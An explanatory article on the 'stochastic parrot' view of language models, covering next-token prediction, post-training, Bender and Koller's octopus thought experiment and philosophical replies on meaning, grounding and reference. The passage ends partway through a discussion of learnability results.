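# The stochastic parrot account of language models: what it claims and how much it explains

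## How language models are trained, and what form, meaning and intent are

The stochastic parrot account is a view about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It holds that these models string words together according to how often the words go together in their training text, and that nothing in the process connects the words with what they mean. The account grew out of two papers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. A year later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell named the view in a second paper. The dispute that followed is partly about what the models do and partly about what words such as "meaning" and "understanding" mean, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

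### Predicting the next token

In the technical sense, a language model is narrower than a chatbot. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines it as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The idea goes back to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess a passage letter by letter and correcting them when they were wrong.

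Current language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token. Text in other languages is split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

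P(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

With a toy vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin give "all", "the", "your" and "that" the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which the softmax function converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. Always picking the most likely token produces generic and repetitive text. If tokens are drawn strictly in proportion to their probability, the many rare tokens have enough combined probability that one is sometimes chosen and makes the sentence incoherent. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. The random choice of tokens is one reason for the word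 "stochastic", which means governed by chance.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. A training program feeds the model real text and, at every position, compares the model's prediction with the token that in fact comes next. The penalty at that position is the cross-entropy loss, which for this task reduces to

loss = −log P(actual next token)

The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it gave it 1/2, and 1.39 if it gave it 1/4. The program averages the loss over many positions and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower that average. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct token at each position. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

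### A model small enough to work by hand

The simplest model that conditions on anything at all looks at one previous word. It is called a bigram model, and one can build it by counting. To get the probability of a word after "the", count how often the pair occurs in the training text and divide by how often "the" occurs:

P(w | the) = C(the w) / C(the)

Let the whole training text be two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the cat". The word "the" occurs four times, twice before "cat" and once each before "mat" and "dog". Counting the other pairs in the same way, with the start and end of a sentence treated as if they were words, gives the complete model:

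| Previous word | Probability of the next word |
|---|---|
| (start) | the 1 |
| the | cat 1/2, mat 1/4, dog 1/4 |
| cat | sat 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| dog | sat 1 |
| sat | on 1 |
| on | the 1 |
| mat | (end) 1 |

Sampling from the table can produce "the dog sat on the mat", which appears nowhere in the training text. Its probability is 1/4 (for "dog") times 1/4 (for "mat"), or 1/16, since every other step is certain. Each of the two training sentences also has a probability of 1/16, as does "the cat sat on the cat", which is also new. Half of the six-word sentences the table can generate are new, and the table is no more likely to repeat its training text than to depart from it.

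Nobody would say that seven rows of fractions understand dogs or mats, so a new string is not, by itself, evidence of more than recombination. Pointing out that chatbots write new sentences therefore does little to rebut the parrot account. New text would count as evidence if it had some further property, such as being the correct answer to a hard question, which this kind of shuffling would almost never produce. The table also makes mistakes, such as "the cat sat on the dog sat on the mat" (probability 1/64), because once it reaches "dog", nothing in the table records that the sentence already has a subject and a verb.

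Counting longer sequences helps, up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin report models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. A model that ignores context scores 962, one that uses the previous word scores 170, and one that uses the previous two scores 109. But longer sequences soon become too rare to count reliably. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows for about 7 × 10^17 different four-word sequences, nearly all of which he never wrote. A four-word model of Shakespeare that has produced "It cannot be" has only six recorded continuations to choose from, and one of the lines it generates, "It cannot be but so", is copied from *King John*. A model based on counts therefore tends to produce rambling text when it uses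 a short context and to copy its source when it uses a long one.

### What changes with a transformer

Large language models avoid that trade-off, at least partly, because they do not store counts. Nearly all of them use a version of the transformer, a kind of neural network. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that are adjusted during training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. If the training text describes steep hills as both "hard" and "difficult" to climb, what the model learns about one word can carry over to the other, whereas in a count table the two words are unrelated rows. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each earlier position matters to the current one and blends in information from those positions accordingly.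 The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and the network uses the last of them to compute the scores for the next token.

A transformer computes its predictions instead of looking them up in a table, so it can predict what follows contexts that never occurred in its training text. It can also condition on hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of one or two. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, which is too many for it to store all of the text word for word, but it could still store much of it.

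The training objective does not determine how such a network computes its predictions. The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so two models that assign the same probabilities incur the same loss even if they work differently inside. For example, if a training text is full of sums such as "17 + 25 = 42", a model could store every sum in the text, or it could develop a procedure for adding. The two models would have the same loss on the stored sums if they predicted them equally well, but they would differ in their inner workings and in how well they predicted sums that were not in the text.

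For a model that can see only one previous word, the relative frequencies in the bigram table are exactly the probabilities that minimise the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. The table and the transformer are therefore fitted to the same objective, and "it only learned to predict the next word" is true of both. That description identifies what training rewarded but gives almost no information about how the model makes its predictions. It does not establish that a model merely shuffles phrases or that a model which predicts so well must understand what it is writing. Deciding between these conclusions requires evidence about particular models.

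### What post-training adds

After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a request to be answered. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early GPT models. Given an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", as if the prompt were part of a list of exercises. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued in English with the dog crossing the road. Both are plausible continuations, but neither follows the instruction. Developers therefore put the model through post-training, usually in three steps.

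The first, instruction tuning, uses example dialogues. The developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response, and train the model to predict the response token by token. They use the same loss as in pretraining but compute it only on the response. This mostly trains the model to select among continuations it could already produce, such as following a question with an answer. The exact selection of tasks may not matter much, since models tuned this way also follow kinds of instructions that were not in the examples.

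Next, people (or, these days, often other models) pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. These comparisons provide information about what not to write, which pretraining and example dialogues lack. However, they record preferences, and people can prefer falsehoods. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin take from a widely used dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is "Yes", and the preferred one claims that all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies in the US.

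In the last step, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however fluent it is. Developers have used problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to doctoral level. Training adjusts the parameters to make what the model did in its correct attempts more likely, so the model learns from its own attempts as well as from text written by others. According to *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training, this training improves performance on verifiable questions and can carry over to more complex behaviour in which the model acts as an agent.

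Jurafsky and Martin remark that a finished chatbot is still just predicting tokens. This is right in the sense that the model still outputs a probability for each token. But after the second and third steps of training, those probabilities no longer estimate how a document found on the web would continue. They reflect what raters liked and what passed a check, so "prediction" now describes the format of the output more than the aim of the training. This matters for Bender and Koller's 2020 argument because they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. A pretrained model that learned from text alone fits that definition, but the chatbots people use today do not, or not strictly. How much this difference matters is disputed.

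### Form, meaning and intent

A shivering guest says to the host, who is next to an open window, "It's cold in here." The stochastic parrot argument depends on distinguishing the form, meaning and intent of remarks like this one.

The form is the observable side of the remark: the sounds, the letters if she sends it as a text message, or the tokens if a computer processes it. Its standing meaning is what the sentence means in English whenever it is used, roughly that the temperature at the speaker's location is low. Reference is the relation between an expression and the particular thing it picks out. "Here" refers to this living room now, but when someone says it elsewhere tomorrow, it will refer to that place, with the same standing meaning. The communicative intent is what the guest is trying to get across, which is that she would like the window shut, though the sentence doesn't mention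 a window.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this last item in his 1957 paper "Meaning". For Grice, to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend it to produce a certain response in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding. The guest's remark meets all three conditions: she wants her friend to shut the window, wants him to see that she wants this, and counts on his shutting it for that reason. If she had instead let her sleeve ride up so that he would notice the goose bumps, while hoping he would take it for an accident, he might still have shut the window, but she would not have meant anything in Grice's sense. Speaker meaning in this sense requires a speaker who has aims and some idea of what is going on in the hearer's mind.

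"Meaning" can refer to any of these, and much of the controversy comes from writers using it for different ones. Bender and Koller reserve it for the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Jurafsky and Martin write that some aspects of meaning can be learned from text alone, such as the similarity between "hard" and "difficult". These positions are compatible, because Bender and Koller also call it well established that vectors computed from text capture similarity between words. They deny that this amounts to a link with anything outside the text.

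A connection between expressions and something outside language, such as objects, perceptions or actions, is usually called grounding. A child who has sat on a mat has grounding for the word "mat" that a dictionary can't provide. Researchers who study conversation also use the term, in a separate sense, for the signals two people use to make sure they have understood each other. One of the main disagreements between the parties is whether grounding requires senses and a body, or whether a model could acquire some of it indirectly from text written by people who have both.

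### Looking for information inside a model

The training objective does not specify how a model makes its predictions, so researchers also examine its activations directly. In this work, a feature is a property of the text, or of the situation it describes, that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of activations. One example could be that the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict such a property from the activations. If the probe does far better than chance on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property. Researchers have used probes to find grammatical structure in language models, including which words depend on which.

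A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input text, and a sufficiently powerful probe may work out the property for itself, in which case its success is evidence about the probe rather than the model. To check whether the model uses the information, researchers can perform an intervention. They edit the activations, for instance by changing the feature for a plural subject to the one for a singular subject, and see whether the output changes as predicted, in this case from "are" to "is". If it does, the model was relying on that information, at least for that sentence. If the output stays the same, the probe may have found something that plays no part in producing the text, or the edit may have missed a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

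## 2020: the octopus and the argument that meaning cannot be learned from form

Bender and Koller based their argument on two older ones about whether handling symbols correctly is enough for a machine to know what they mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces their octopus thought experiment back to those arguments and describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write.

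### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to some researchers' claim that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale understood short stories because it could answer questions about them. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story leaves this unstated. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a room with piles of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for choosing which characters to hand out in reply to those that come in, based only on their shapes. The people outside are sending him stories and questions, and with good enough rules his answers would pass for a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of it, and a computer following the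 same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. One common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know what any character meant.

Ten years later the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could get their meaning. His example was learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. This is very hard for someone who already speaks another language, but scholars of dead languages manage something like it by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first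 language. He proposed tying a basic stock of words to perception. To use the word "horse", a learner needs an internal detector that tells horses from other things by the patterns they produce on the senses. Other words can then get their meaning from descriptions that use these basic words.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's 1990 argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that combine symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. Language models are neural networks, so Harnad's argument has to be extended somewhat before it applies to them. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad called a language model a "super-dictionary". It can lengthen a definition for as long as the reader likes, which helps people whose words are already grounded, but in his view it has no grounding of its own.

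Like Searle, Bender and Koller doubt that good conversation is evidence of understanding, but they differ from him on two points. Searle begins by granting that the answers are perfect, whereas they argue that a system trained only on form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Searle also held that adding cameras and motors would make no difference, because the man in the room would only be receiving more characters, some of them from a camera. Bender and Koller think links to the world are what such a system lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes Searle's narrow conclusion, that programming a computer could not produce real understanding, from a broad one, that human minds are not computational systems. Bender and Koller's argument requires neither conclusion, since it concerns what a system can learn from a certain kind of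 data and leaves open that a computer with better data might understand.

### What the two authors mean by meaning

According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the 2020 paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won the award for best thematic paper at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The prominent models of the time were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and researchers had begun to write that such models "understand" or "comprehend" text. Bender and Koller cited two studies in which BERT scored well on reasoning tests by using superficial cues in the test data, but their own argument was theoretical. They argued that no system exposed only to form could learn meaning, however well it scored on tests.

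They define their terms as relations, that is, as sets of pairs. Let E be the expressions of a language, I the communicative intents people have, and S the standing meanings of expressions. Then meaning (M) and conventional meaning (C) are

M ⊆ E × I

C ⊆ E × S

Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent people can use it to convey, and each pair (e, s) in C joins an expression to its standing meaning. For the shivering guest's "It's cold in here", C contains a single pair, but M contains many, because a guest can use the sentence to get a window shut and a wine merchant can use it to recommend a cellar. On this definition, understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The slides of the authors' conference talk, which appear in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture, add the words "in a context", because M pairs the guest's sentence with several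 intents and the host can work out which one the guest has only from the situation.

A speaker with an intent picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The hearer recovers the standing meaning, then combines it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to work out the intent. For example, if a man says that a photographer asked him to "do a Napoleon", the hearer has to work out that the photographer wanted him to put a hand inside his coat. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026) still treats standing meaning as only the first step. In an example from that lecture, one person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. If the first person concludes that the other recommends taking the umbrella, the other can fairly object that she never said so.

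Standing meanings must also have interpretations, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. This requirement excludes the vectors inside a neural network. It also excludes a diagram of a sentence's logical structure, though Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn that structure from form. The world need not be physical, since bank accounts, file systems and imaginary situations all count as outside language. A communicative intent need not match the facts either, because liars and people who are mistaken have such intents too.

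Bender and Koller argue that form gives too little information to learn either M or C. On their account, a model trained only on form can't recover what a person is getting at, and it can't meet the less demanding standard of knowing what sentences mean in English either.

### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and the two use them to type messages to each other. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can never see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns.

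The authors grant that O learns to predict with great accuracy how B will reply to A. O also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts, and perhaps works out that it can swap them for one another, much as a language model gives such words similar embeddings. But if O were shown a coconut, a rope and a nail, it could not pick out the coconut, because it has never encountered any of these objects together with its name.

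Then O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This may well work as long as A wants to chat about her day. O can produce new sentences like B's, and Bender and Koller compare it to a chatbot. Such conversation is mainly social, so its sentences need only fit together and don't have to match anything on either island. Bender and Koller mean this part of the story to show that fluent and even original conversation is possible without meaning. The seven-row bigram table already shows the same for individual sentences.

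One day A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks for his experiences and suggestions. O could not build the catapult even if it had the materials, because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, which the authors explain by her assumption that whoever writes English to her has something to convey. She combines the standing meaning of the words with what she knows of B and infers an intent that nobody had, so on this analysis she supplies the sense she finds in the reply. The example also depends on A not following up, since the reply contains neither the experiences nor the suggestions she asked for.

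Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O has no stock reply to this. The authors write that O would fail the test at this point, if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed the deception. The example is meant to show that a lack of meaning must sooner or later affect what a system writes. Listening for longer would not help O, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

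This last step is weaker than the scenes before it. It assumes that O must either know the meaning or have memorised replies, although Bender and Koller have already granted that O can generalise from one message to others like it. The story cannot show how far such generalisation can go. Bender and Koller also say that A's request about the bear calls for reasoning and creative thinking as well as a link between words and things, so a bad answer would not show which of these O lacked.

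### GPT-2 and the bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried the emergency on a real language model, GPT-2. When they asked what someone with only some sticks should do about a bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 continues documents instead of answering questions, so they then made the test fairer by writing the request as a story in which a man called Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and printed its first five continuations without selecting among them.

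In the first, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. In the second, Robinson is told to go back to civilisation and get his gun. In the third, he is told to place the sticks over his head, after which his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. The fourth offers the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turns into a news report about wildlife officers. In the fifth, the advice is to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. When the authors replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They found no characters that worked better than the survivalist and Robinson.

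They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five attempts gave a number (seven, six, ten and five) and the other gave none.

Bender and Koller argued that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks but did not know what the words meant. The outputs fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with GPT-2 being a weak model, which would write bad advice whatever the limits of learning from text. The arithmetic example helps to compare the two explanations, because Bender and Koller added that the sum would be beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed when larger models trained on the same task learned to add small numbers. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, language models could also write computer programs and pass entrance exams for graduate and law schools. The appendix therefore shows only what one model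 did in 2019.

### Java without a computer, photographs without captions

Because the octopus has to reason as well as learn English, Bender and Koller add two cases meant to isolate the learning of meaning. One uses Java. Programming languages are designed to be unambiguous, so the difference between what an expression means and what someone means by it matters much less. The meaning of a Java program is the function from inputs to outputs that a computer carries out when it runs the program. For a program that reads a number and prints its double, the meaning is the function that takes 3 to 6 and 10 to 20.

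In one thought experiment, a language model of any type trains for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data contains only the text of the programs, with no compiler (the software that translates code into instructions a machine can run) and no sample inputs or outputs. The test is to give the model a program and ask for the result of running it.

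In the other case, a model learns to predict English text and separately trains on a very large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the text to the pictures. The testers then show it a photograph and ask how many dogs in it are jumping. Or they tell it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask it to mark the part of the picture that is cute.

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and intended them to be. They argue that the tests seem unfair because the training data lack meaning. A system that knew the meaning of Java could run a program, and one that knew the meaning of English could answer questions about a picture.

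In the photograph case, suppose the text contains three nouns and the pictures show three kinds of thing. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the nouns to the things, and neither training task rewards the right match over the others. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800 ways. A learner might still find the right match, because words that often occur together may name things that often appear together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that representations learned separately from text and from images are similar enough in structure for researchers to line them up.

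Real code on GitHub complicates the Java example because it includes unit tests, short passages of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller acknowledge this and accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the tests. They add that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form. They give no reason why a learner could not discover for itself what the tests are about. Researchers have since trained models on programs to see what the models learn.

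### The argument in steps

Stripped of its illustrations, the argument has three premises.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely the communicative intents that people use the expressions to convey, by way of their standing meanings. (Definition)
2. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contain only form. (Training data)
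3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out the relation between expressions and communicative intents, or between expressions and standing meanings. (Learnability)
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's definition of understanding and their premise about training data establish that a model sees expressions without the intents behind them, but not that it is unable to infer those intents. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) is therefore too quick to take the conclusion to follow from the definition. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a "projection" of the islanders' intents into linguistic form, and call it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. A single shadow of an object fits many shapes, but shadows cast from many angles can narrow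 the shape down considerably. A vast body of text might likewise narrow down the intents enough to infer them. Premise 3 is that it does not, and Bender and Koller support this with thought experiments rather than a proof. Much of the later criticism concerns this premise or the definition.

Some philosophers base the octopus argument on causation. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) presents it, a model that has only text cannot represent things outside language because it lacks the right causal or informational relations to them. Even a model that inferred everything correctly might still fail to refer to coconuts, because nothing in its history connects it with them in the right way. This conclusion is harder to overturn by experiment, but only for readers who accept that meaning requires such a connection.

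The bear and the infinite list of replies belong to a second argument, which builds on the first. In this argument, people keep forming new intents, and a system without meaning could match their replies only by memorising infinitely many, so its use of language must eventually diverge from that of a speaker who has meaning. Only this second argument predicts anything about a model's output. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the first argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, though not all, and notes that it does not by itself predict how models will behave on tasks done entirely in language. Even if a model succeeded at every such task, the conclusion in step 4 could still be true.

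Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from text in two languages without any examples of one translated into the other. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. The same reply could be made about any other text task, so good results can refute the forecast that models' output will reveal a lack of understanding without forcing anyone to abandon the claim that meaning cannot be learned from form.

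### Training data that carry more than form

The argument covers only systems trained on form alone, so it is narrower than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller write that if a developer adds grounding data to the text, a system can conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They mention photographs paired with text, and records of dialogue that include signs of whether a message was understood, such as where the hearer looked, and call this an exciting line of research.

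They even exempt some training on text alone. In a common exercise, people label pairs of sentences according to whether the first entails the second. The labels are also text, but they mark a relation of meaning, so a sufficiently sophisticated model might, they say, learn some aspects of meaning from such data. They are less sure about "tl;dr", the internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, which researchers had used to make GPT-2 summarise. They leave the reader to decide whether the model had learned to produce summaries without understanding the text or whether the abbreviation supplied a signal beyond pure form.

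By that standard, the human preferences and automatic checks used in post-training also contain more than form, so the 2020 argument does not cover a chatbot trained with them. This does not show that the chatbot has learned what its words mean. A record that people preferred one answer to another contains little information about what anyone meant, and Bender and Koller allow that a model can learn meaning only to the extent that its data represent it. They also warn that models can do well on labelled data by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording.

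### What children need

Bender and Koller cite studies of children to dispute the claim that children learn language just by listening, which some people had offered as a reason to expect language models to learn meaning. In 1976, Snow and colleagues remarked in passing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Kuhl showed in 2007 that infants growing up with English could learn to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

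Word learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from a person who was attending to it with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Tomasello and Farrar found larger vocabularies among toddlers whose caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at. Brooks and Meltzoff found that infants who more often followed an adult's gaze while vocalising at 10 to 11 months tended to understand more words seven or eight months later.

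This evidence answers the claim about children well, but it gives much weaker support to Bender and Koller's further conclusion that one should not expect machines to learn meaning from form either. Telling Mandarin sounds apart is a matter of form, so if infants cannot learn even that from a broadcast, the cause is how infants learn, not a lack of information in the recording. Language models learn a good deal of grammar from text without interacting with anyone, as Bender and Koller acknowledge. Television also pairs speech with moving pictures, so if the Dutch children's experience did carry over to machines, it would also count against training on captioned photographs, which Bender and Koller regard as promising.

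## Replies to the octopus argument, 2020 to 2026

Critics have disputed all three premises of the 2020 argument: its definition of meaning, its claim about training data and its claim about what a learner can get from form. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) considered the dispute as a whole in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They thought it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding by themselves, but they knew of no definitive reason to rule it out, so they judged that scepticism about future models might be premature.

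### Whether meaning comes in degrees

Julian Michael wrote *To Dissect an Octopus* after following the debate at the 2020 conference. One of his main objections is to treating meaning as something a system has either learned or not. He imagines that the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) without knowing what "light" or "warm" means. It then follows the cable ashore and asks A to demonstrate the words at the ends of the scales. After that it can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that the learning must have happened "partly underwater, and partly on land".

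The octopus was missing little information. Suppose it knew that its three scales matched three dimensions of colour, but not which scale matched which dimension or which way each one ran. There would be 3! × 2³ = 48 possibilities, and six well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the right one. Those six answers would fix every colour word on the scales, however many there were.

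Michael points out that statisticians often infer things that appear nowhere in their data. In a standard textbook exercise, a diary records only how many ice creams someone ate each day, and a program infers from it that there were two kinds of day, which turn out to be hot and cold. The program can't tell which kind is which without information about the weather. It also relies on the strong assumption that hidden states of a certain sort produced the numbers.

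Bender and Koller can accept most of this. In the conference chat, Bender agreed that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle combine that toehold with the patterns and get a long way. The toehold is not form, so their claim that form is not enough still holds. But the claim is much weaker, because a model trained on all written text might lack only a toehold, and Michael thinks it plausible that a small one would be enough.

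Michael also agrees with them on an important point. A model's training text contains what encyclopaedias report, what people commonly believe, what schools teach and what the news covers. These overlap with the facts but also disagree with one another. He sees no reason to believe that a model distinguishes them or gives the facts any special status, so its users have to specify what counts as a fact.

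### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning more directly. They take Bender and Koller to assume that words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and argue that this can't be right in general. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine", though nobody could ever see one. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, exist only online or be bigger than a house, and people who had never considered such things would still recognise them as stamps. These stamps all share the role of being paid for and attached to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

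Piantadosi and Hill defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some words and not for others. On this view, finding out what a model's words mean, if anything, requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data and training objective can't settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill think a model has acquired some of the meaning of "postage stamp" once it assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered.

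Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Bender and Koller, who never required a physical object for every word. They do require that an expression be interpreted in terms of something other than language. On this point they have a good answer to conceptual role theory, because the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject.

Piantadosi and Hill write that the symbol AND means logical conjunction only if it combines with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way. People normally read the symbols T, F, ∧, ∨ and ¬ as "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". If they instead read T as "false", F as "true", ∧ as "or" and ∨ as "and", and left ¬ alone, every correct equation would still be correct. For example, (T ∧ F) = F normally means that "true and false" is false, and on the new reading it means that "false or true" is true. The relations among the five symbols therefore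 do not determine which symbol means "and". A full human language has many more connections, such as people trying to assert what is true and getting into trouble for asserting what is false. These may rule out most of the alternative readings, but how many would remain is an open question.

Piantadosi and Hill also compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Such people have part of the concept, and learning the chemistry enriches it. The comparison supports the idea that meaning comes in degrees, but it overstates how similar the octopus is to these people. People could point to water and drink it long before chemistry existed, whereas the octopus can't pick out anything on the islands that its words refer to.

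### Reference handed down by other speakers

Even if reference is essential to meaning, it may not require contact with the thing referred to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply an idea associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that a word can refer through its history of use. Suppose a student writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and knows nothing else about him. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because other people passed the name on in a chain that leads back to him. If ants happened to leave a trail that spelled the same sentence, they would have made no claim about anyone.

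Language models are trained on text written by members of a community whose words have histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world does not by itself prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether reference requires something else, such as an intention to use words as the community does.

Bender and Koller could accept that reference can be inherited and still keep their conclusion. The words in a library book also refer to things, and nobody thinks the book understands them. If reference can be inherited, then "coconut" refers to coconuts in the octopus's messages too, but the octopus still can't use that connection to pick out a coconut.

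In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the comparison with a library. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models, like photocopiers and printing presses, transmit content but cannot create any. They first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from what people wrote with the same words.

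New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose a chatbot makes up a name for a path in someone's garden and uses it to give directions. Nobody had used the name for that path before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald note that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationist philosophers hold that any system has these if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which means even very simple systems can have them. A defender of Bender and Koller can answthat the garden's owner does the referring, by adopting the name the chatbot produced. The disagreement then depends on whether chatbots have intentions.

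### What a learner can get from assertions

The learnability premise is the one most open to proof and experiment. The discussion began with unit tests in real Java code. Many of these tests contain `assertEquals(f(x),` followed by the value that f returns for x. Michael observes that to predict the next token there, a model has in effect to run f on x. Its developers don't need to teach it to look for tests, because they come up in ordinary prediction. He cautions, however, that programmers choose which values to test, and if they choose systematically, a learner might not be able to separate their habits from the rules of Java.

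Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied an idealised version of the problem. Their learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer, which is more than any real collection of code provides. After a finite number of queries, the learner must produce a representation for each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in whatever context it is given. If it always can, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language.

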